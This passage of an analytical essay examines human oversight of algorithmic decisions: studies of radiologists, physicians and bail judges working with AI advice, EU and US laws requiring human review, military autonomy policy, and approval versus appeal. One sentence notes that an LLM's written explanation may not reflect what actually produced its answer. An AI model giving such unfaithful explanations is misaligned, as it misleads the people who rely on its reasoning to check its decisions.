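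The radiologists had read about the tool's accuracy, studied 50 examples of its output and passed a test on the instructions, so ignorance of the tool doesn't easily explain their mistakes. Experience didn't reliably predict who would benefit from the AI. About 48 percent of the radiologists improved with it. According to a later analysis that Agarwal and colleagues cite, those with a realistic idea of their own accuracy improved most.

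### Physicians with GPT-4

The radiologists' AI gave them only a number. An LLM can also give reasons and answer questions, which might make its advice easier to weigh. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* with 50 physicians. All of them worked through written cases with their usual reference sources, and one group could also use GPT-4. Specialists graded the physicians' reasoning and diagnoses without knowing which group each answer came from.

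*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the physicians' median scores as 76 percent with GPT-4 and 74 percent without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92 percent, 16 points above the physicians who had only their usual sources, though the confidence interval was very wide, from 2 to 30. Physicians averaged 519 seconds per case with GPT-4 and 565 without it, a difference that could be due to chance, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

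Goh and colleagues suggested several reasons why the physicians didn't benefit more. The physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first idea, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. The trial didn't test these explanations. As in Brodeur and colleagues' management cases, the grading may also have favoured the model's longer answers, because answers earned credit for the evidence for and against each diagnosis and for next steps.

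Physicians did benefit from GPT-4 in a second trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*. In five cases, 92 physicians answered questions about what to do next that had no clear right answers. Those who could use GPT-4 scored higher than those with only their usual sources. This fits Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that people gain more from AI when they have to write something than when they choose between options. But answers earned marks for including items from a list drawn up by experts, so the model may have helped mainly by reminding physicians to mention more of them. On the ward, it would matter more whether the model changed the decision and whether the change was for the better.

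### Accepting or overriding

Bail hearings give better evidence about human review, because judges there make real decisions after seeing a recommendation. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large American city where an algorithm scores each defendant's risk and recommends release or detention. Judges could override the recommendations, and did so for 12 percent of those to release and 54 percent of those to detain, according to NBER's summary of the research, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

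A judge who jails more people will see less misconduct, such as missed court dates and new arrests, even if they are no better at predicting it. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. As in the New York study, they used the records of more lenient judges to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released.

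On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent would have done better by randomly choosing which recommendations to override. This is stronger evidence against routine overrides than the New York simulation, because these judges had the algorithm's advice when they made their decisions.

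The other 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues did and used the information it had in much the same way, but they differed in how they used information it didn't have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while the worse judges put more weight on demographic factors, including race.

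The worse judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, they became less likely to release other defendants, by as much as 12 percentage points. The better judges did not react this way. They had about as many years of experience as the rest, so a court could not have identified them by seniority, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

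The best evidence in favour of overrides comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and since August 2016 a tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20. The highest-risk cases are labelled for investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. For a time, a technical fault fed the tool wrong data, often by recording a zero where a family had a history with public services. De-Arteaga and colleagues later worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with what the staff had done.

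Among cases that showed a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of those whose true score was higher, but only about 30 percent of the rest. They seem to have been right, because after a visit, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the others. Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66 percent of all cases with the label and 57 percent of those that should not have had it.

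De-Arteaga and colleagues judged the staff mainly by how closely they matched the score that the tool would have given with correct data. So the results show that people can protect families from a broken tool, but not that they would improve on a working one. The staff also had an unusual advantage because they could hear the call and look up the family's real history in another system. A zero that contradicts a thick file is like Meehl's broken leg, a plain fact that the formula missed. The bail judges had few such facts, so most of the time they were replacing the tool's forecast with their own.

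People may also accept a recommendation because that is safer for them. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases with and without a recommendation to the judge. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common in borderline cases. Albright thinks that recommendations change the consequences judges face for certain decisions. For example, if a released defendant commits a crime, having followed the algorithm gives the judge an excuse. A low override rate could then reflect judges' fear of blame as much as their trust in the algorithm.

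### Keeping the skill to review

A reviewer also has to stay good at the work she reviews, which is difficult if the machine now does most of it. Shaw and Nave cite research on endoscopy (examining the inside of the body with a camera) reporting that repeated reliance on AI can make physicians worse at diagnosis without it. An organisation that relies on human review still needs this skill, most of all when the machine fails, so losing it does more harm than losing a skill nobody needs any more, such as long division.

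Even a moderate loss could remove most of the benefit. In the invented example, the doctor caught 40 percent of the errors of a machine that was right 70 percent of the time, and her review raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points. If she later caught only 20 percent and still spoiled 5 percent of the right answers, the gain would fall to 2.5 points. The hospital might not notice, because she would still sign off every case.

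The hotline staff in Allegheny County had learned to assess calls before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff hired later would catch the same errors, and suggest that they may need training to read the underlying records themselves. A hospital could check whether its doctors can still judge cases on their own by giving them some without the machine's advice and tracking their accuracy from year to year.

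### Changes that researchers have tested

The most obvious way to protect a reviewer's judgement is to have her record it before she sees the machine's. In one part of the radiology experiment, 35 radiologists read 50 X-rays without the AI and then read them again with it. This didn't solve the problem. The data in which Agarwal and colleagues detected the two weighing mistakes came partly from this group, and they found no sign that the order of the readings affected diagnostic quality. A radiologist who has recorded 10 percent must still decide what to do when the AI gives 40. The hybrid confirmation tree avoids this because the first person never has to weigh the machine's answer.

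Many developers add an explanation or a confidence level to the machine's answer, but neither made a significant difference to how well the person and machine performed together across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. Giving the reviewer more information about the case itself looks more promising. The clinical history improved the radiologists' accuracy, and De-Arteaga and colleagues believe that the hotline staff could catch faulty scores largely because they had access to the original records.

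Rewards have had mixed results. Offering the radiologists a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. This improved their performance, but faulty advice still made them less accurate than they were without the chatbot.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that public pressure just before a re-election vote made judges much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The judges returned to their old habits soon after the vote, and the rate of misconduct among defendants hardly changed.

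An organisation could also give the person and the machine different parts of a task, so that neither reviews the other. Only three of the 106 experiments in the meta-analysis tested this. On average, the pair outperformed the better of the two working alone by 0.22, but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a substantial loss or a large gain.

The bail study also suggests choosing reviewers by their results, an idea that has had less attention. A court could let judges keep their discretion if their overrides reduce misconduct, and require the others to give stronger reasons for departing from the algorithm. It would need to record every override and its outcome, over enough cases to tell skill from luck. This would be harder for a hospital, because the doctor's decision itself affects whether the patient recovers.

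## What the law asks of human oversight, and reasons other than accuracy

A court that chose its reviewers by their results might find that none improved on the machine, but in many fields the law would still require a person to take part. Legislators and officials have written such rules for credit, employment, policing and war, and the rules differ greatly in what they require the person to do.

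### Decisions based "solely" on a machine

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

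The word "solely" leaves a loophole. A bank could have a clerk click "confirm" on every refusal and say that a human had decided. European data protection regulators tried to prevent this with guidance that the person must be meaningfully involved and have the authority and competence to change the result.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a score estimating how likely the applicant was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had little protection, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score as it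 would a decision.

Under the ruling, the machine's actual influence matters more than the presence of a clerk. But "draws strongly" is vague. The court heard that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases, but set no percentage for other lenders. If a loan officer often departed from the score, Article 22 probably wouldn't apply to her bank's lending decisions, even if her departures made them worse. The article protects people from decisions made without human involvement, but doesn't require that involvement to improve the decisions.

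### Oversight built into the product

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also regulates how AI systems are designed. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. Developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera to a police list, nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it.

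A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. None of these duties has taken effect yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

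Article 14 reflects how people behave more realistically than Article 22 does, but making overseers aware of the risks is a weak remedy. The radiologists who weighed an AI's predictions badly had studied the tool beforehand. A developer could give the overseer clear displays, a warning about automation bias and a stop button, and the overseer might still make the system less accurate. Regulators would find this out only if they required the person and the system to be tested together.

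### Judgement over the use of force

The target of a weapon cannot contest the decision afterwards, so any human judgement has to come before the attack. The US Defense Department issued its policy, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, for which a person selects the targets.

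The directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks, the American government called "appropriate" a flexible term and said that the right level of human judgement could differ between weapons and situations. The crew of a ship under missile attack may have only seconds to respond, so the captain might exercise judgement beforehand by deciding when to switch on an automatic gun and what it may fire at.

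Allied governments also use terms that are open to interpretation. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes British policy as requiring "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's as requiring "appropriate levels of judgment and care". *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a gap in American policy that exists because people can't agree on what even the basic term "autonomous weapons" means.

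The 2023 directive may not last. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered the department to update it within 90 days and review it every year. In a letter a week later, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks if the revision sped up deployment, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The deadline passed in early September, but no published replacement has been found.

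The department had already changed its guidance on choosing targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a document approved in April that envisages moving from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A person monitoring such a system is still in the loop if she can stop an action in time, but the action goes ahead if she does nothing. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

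Early in 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over limits on the military's use of AI, including how much human control to require. The Pentagon had adopted a policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, the Pentagon took what the article calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company. An appeals court has since upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, according to a headline listed beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

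The June memorandum also tells agencies to make sure that no company can disable or block an AI system that the military depends on. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), reads the memorandum as ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

There are two disagreements here. One is whether current models are reliable enough to choose targets, which tests could help to answer. The other is whether the supplier or the government should decide how much human control a weapon needs, which a more accurate model would not settle. An elected government has a stronger claim than a company to set military policy, but its policy may still leave commanders too little time or information to exercise judgement.

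### Firing an employee in California

California law will soon be more specific about what a reviewer has to do. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the No Robo Bosses Act on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*. Under the Act, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they rely on one "primarily", a person must corroborate its output. The reviewer can use the information behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel records and witness interviews, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

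The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on the system, that a person corroborated the output, and whom to contact. On request, it must describe the worker's data that the system used.

National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives an earlier start date of 1 January 2027. It also gives the example of software that reads an employee's timecards and flags her as chronically absent. A reviewer opens her file and finds that she was on protected leave, so the employer can't use the flag against her. People correct this kind of error well, as in Meehl's broken-leg example.

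Other errors may survive the review. A reviewer who is allowed to rely on "the information underlying the output" can read the same timecards, reach the same conclusion and add no independent evidence, much like the second nurse who copied the first one's note. The California Legislature's analysis of an earlier draft describes a stricter duty to conduct "an independent investigation". A reviewer asked to "corroborate" the output may also look for support for a conclusion she has already seen. She would probably catch more mistakes if she were told to look for reasons the flag might be wrong.

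The law is narrow by design. Newsom vetoed a broader bill in October 2025 because he thought it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using harmless tools (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). The new law doesn't cover hiring or promotion, and ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* notes that legislators removed protections for gig workers. An employer can also avoid the duty to corroborate by showing that it didn't rely "primarily" on the software, which may be hard for a fired worker to disprove.

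### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He thinks most of them wrongly assume that people can reliably carry out the oversight required of them, such as spotting an algorithm's errors and giving its advice the right weight. He argues that this assumption makes governments feel free to adopt faulty or controversial tools that they might otherwise have rejected.

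A 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling illustrates the danger. Eric Loomis objected to a judge's use of COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, because its maker kept the method secret. The court allowed judges to consult such scores at sentencing as long as the score did not determine the sentence and came with written warnings about its limits. The court thus relied partly on the judge's discretion to justify allowing the tool, but a warning doesn't show that judges can work out how far to discount a score when they can't see how it was calculated.

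Better-designed review might help, but reviewers would still have little time. Hindi (2025), in *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*, quotes Green as saying that reviewers often have many cases to get through on a tight schedule.

Green would put the burden of proof on the agency that wants to use an algorithm. A welfare department would first have to justify using one for this decision at all. If it proposed that caseworkers check the results, it would need evidence that they can, for example from a trial in which they tried to find known errors. The public would then review the department's justification and evidence through a democratic process, and the department could not use the tool without approval.

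One reply is that Green's evidence concerns only part of what people in the loop are for. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list several roles besides correcting errors, such as taking over when a system breaks down, justifying a decision, slowing it down, and treating the person affected with respect. They want legislators to say which role they intend, because someone who is there to explain decisions needs different training and powers from someone who is there to catch mistakes. This weakens Green's first objection but supports his complaint that legislators often require a human without saying what that person should achieve.

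Johann Laux of Oxford replies in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that governments should design oversight on the assumption that overseers may be incompetent or have bad motives. Governments could have groups make decisions, limit how long each overseer serves and have someone else check the overseers. His proposal is compatible with Green's, since an agency could adopt these safeguards and still have to show that they work.

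A harder problem for Green is that caseworkers without an algorithm may make more mistakes than the algorithm would. If they do, every month spent waiting for proof harms the people they misjudge. Nobody required those caseworkers to prove their accuracy either. It is still reasonable to require more of the algorithm, because one agency can apply it to every claimant at once, but the test should compare it with the existing service rather than with perfection. Public approval can also give a bad system false legitimacy, as a human signature can, unless the agency has to publish the test results before anyone votes.

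### Someone to answer for the decision

Even if a machine passed Green's test so convincingly that human review could only make its decisions less accurate, some reasons for keeping a person would remain. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq considered whether such reasons could support a general right to have a person decide. He examined accuracy, people's interests in taking part and receiving reasons, the quality of the state's own reasoning, and harm to third parties, and concluded that none of them justified such a right. He preferred a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court and which would take account of due process, privacy and discrimination.

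The most common reason for keeping a person involved in decisions is that somebody should be answerable for them, and a machine can't lose its job, apologise or go to prison. The June memorandum on military AI, for example, says that commanders and heads of agencies remain responsible and accountable for keeping the use of AI within the law.

In a 2019 paper that The Straits Times quotes, Madeleine Clare Elish, who studied automation accidents, argued that a person in an automated system may become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame when the whole system fails. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

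A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 fits her description. A self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but the software kept changing its classification of her. Uber had set the car's original emergency braking to switch off during automated driving and had reduced the crew from two people to one. The remaining operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was watching a video on her phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber, while Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

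Vasquez was at fault, but punishing her did not fix the software, the brakes or the decision to leave one person watching a machine that rarely required intervention. People deserve blame only to the extent that they had the information, time and power to prevent the harm. A doctor who has ten seconds for each transfer cannot fairly be held responsible for the transfers just because she signed them.

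An organisation can be answerable without a person approving each case. A hospital, for example, chooses the software, sets its threshold and decides how many doctors to employ, and named managers can answer for those choices. The hospital can also pay compensation and replace the system, which the doctor on call cannot do. Accountability is a strong reason to make people responsible for the system, but a much weaker reason to have a person sign every decision.

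### A hearing and reasons

People who lose their benefits or their jobs often want to tell their side to someone who will listen. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, students judged a procedure fairer if they could give their opinion, even after the decision had been made and they could not change it. They judged it fairer still if they spoke before the decision.

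The experiment supports giving people a hearing for reasons other than accuracy, but it also shows how an organisation could abuse one. It could hire sympathetic staff to listen to complaints but give them no power to change anything. These staff would be crumple zones that absorb anger instead of legal blame. A hearing is real only if what the person says can change the result. Huq's doubt is also persuasive here, because officials decide many matters from a file and never meet the people affected. If those people have no right to a hearing now, replacing the official with a machine doesn't take one away.

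The person also needs reasons she can challenge. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract costing about ten euros a month, on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

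Human decision-makers are not always better at explaining their decisions. The bail judges who became stricter after seeing an unrelated violent case are unlikely to have given that case as their reason. An organisation can rerun its software with one fact changed to see whether the answer changes, but nobody can make a judge forget the violent case and decide again. An LLM's written explanation may also fail to reflect what produced its answer, so an organisation should test the explanation by rerunning the software in the same way.

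Challenges to a decision differ in who has to answer them. If a worker says that the software counted her leave as absence, another program could check the dates. But if she says that nobody should lose a job over three absences in a year, she is challenging the rule, and somebody with authority to change the rule has to answer her.

### Authority over disputed values

Schneier's argument that people should settle conflicts of value applies most clearly when officials choose a rule. The Polish boards decide who needs constant care, for example, but a legislature or ministry that voters can hold to account should decide whether "basic life needs" include friendship. A physician who applies her own reading to one applicant has no such mandate. Having a person approve each case could even make things worse, because the answer would then depend on the assessor's profession.

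Some choices, such as where a dying patient spends his last weeks, belong to the person affected. If he is too ill to decide, the decision should fall to someone he has chosen or someone the law appoints. A machine could record and apply his wishes. Its accuracy would then matter a great deal, but only because he had already made the choice.

There is also a case for discretion when a rule must be applied to a situation its drafters never considered. They cannot have settled the conflict in advance, so someone has to settle it when it arises. Huq's preferred right, to a well-calibrated machine decision, offers little help here, because a machine can be well calibrated only about questions that have a correct answer.

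### One error repeated everywhere

The last reason concerns the pattern of errors rather than their number. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a good applicant 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same software and get the same answer, the chance is 20 percent, even though the average accuracy is the same in both cases.

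Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud in unemployment claims. A state review later found that about 85 percent of roughly 40,000 fraud findings made by the computer alone were wrong. Staff had taken some part in about 22,600 other findings, and 44 percent of those were also wrong. The two groups of cases may have differed, so the gap between the error rates doesn't measure the staff's effect. But their involvement didn't prevent thousands of people from being falsely accused.

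Adding a reviewer to each case does not restore independence if every reviewer sees the same recommendation first. Organisations can get more variety by using different systems, or by having some people judge cases without seeing the machine's answer. However, some of that variety is the noise that made insurance premiums depend on which underwriter was free. Shared errors also have an advantage, because an engineer who finds one can correct it for everybody. The best protection is therefore to check a sample of decisions early for patterns of error, and to have someone who can switch the system off.

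### Approval or appeal

Most of these reasons require a person to be available but don't determine when. The US Supreme Court has faced a similar question about when to hold a hearing. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), it held that a state must give people a hearing before it stops their welfare payments, because they might have nothing to live on while they waited. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability benefits first and hold the full hearing afterwards. The court weighed what the person stood to lose, the risk of error, how far another safeguard would reduce that risk, and the burden on the government.

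The same comparison applies to approving a machine's decisions or hearing appeals against them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a benefits system refuses 2,000 claims, of which 250 are valid. Among those refused, 40 percent of the people with valid claims appeal, as do 10 percent of the others. In either role, an official reverses 40 percent of the wrong refusals she reviews and, by mistake, 5 percent of the right ones.

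| Arrangement | Files she reads | Wrong refusals reversed | Right refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| She must approve every refusal | 2,000 | 100 | about 88 |
| She hears appeals | 275 | 40 | about 9 |

Appeals correct about 31 errors on balance, compared with 12, and take about a seventh of the work. Wrong refusals make up 36 percent of the appeals but only 12.5 percent of all refusals, because claimants know facts about their own cases that are missing from the machine's data. With fewer files, the official could also spend longer on each and hear the claimant in person. If that raised the share of wrong refusals she reversed to 80 percent, she would reverse 80 of them.

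If the official is no better at judging appeals, approval still helps more of the people whom the machine wronged. An agency that considers a wrongful refusal far worse than a wrongful payment might reasonably prefer approval. Appeals do nothing for the 150 people with valid claims who never appeal, and these may be the people who are most ill or least confident with forms. In Michigan, some people learned of the accusation only when the state seized their tax refunds. An agency that relies on appeals should therefore make them easy, keep paying while they are pending where it can, and check a sample of uncontested refusals.

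Green also criticises human review after the fact, and an appeal can fail for the same reasons as prior approval if the official defers to the machine's original answer. Huq's conclusion is easier to reconcile with appeals than with a right to have a human decide every case from the start, because a person steps in only when someone has a specific objection, and the machine, which is more accurate on average, decides the other cases.

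An appeal can't undo an air strike, and a patient who collapses on the ward may die before they can appeal. In decisions like these, a person has to exercise judgement before the harm happens. That person, whether a captain setting the limits of an automatic gun or a doctor at the bedside, needs enough time and information to say no.
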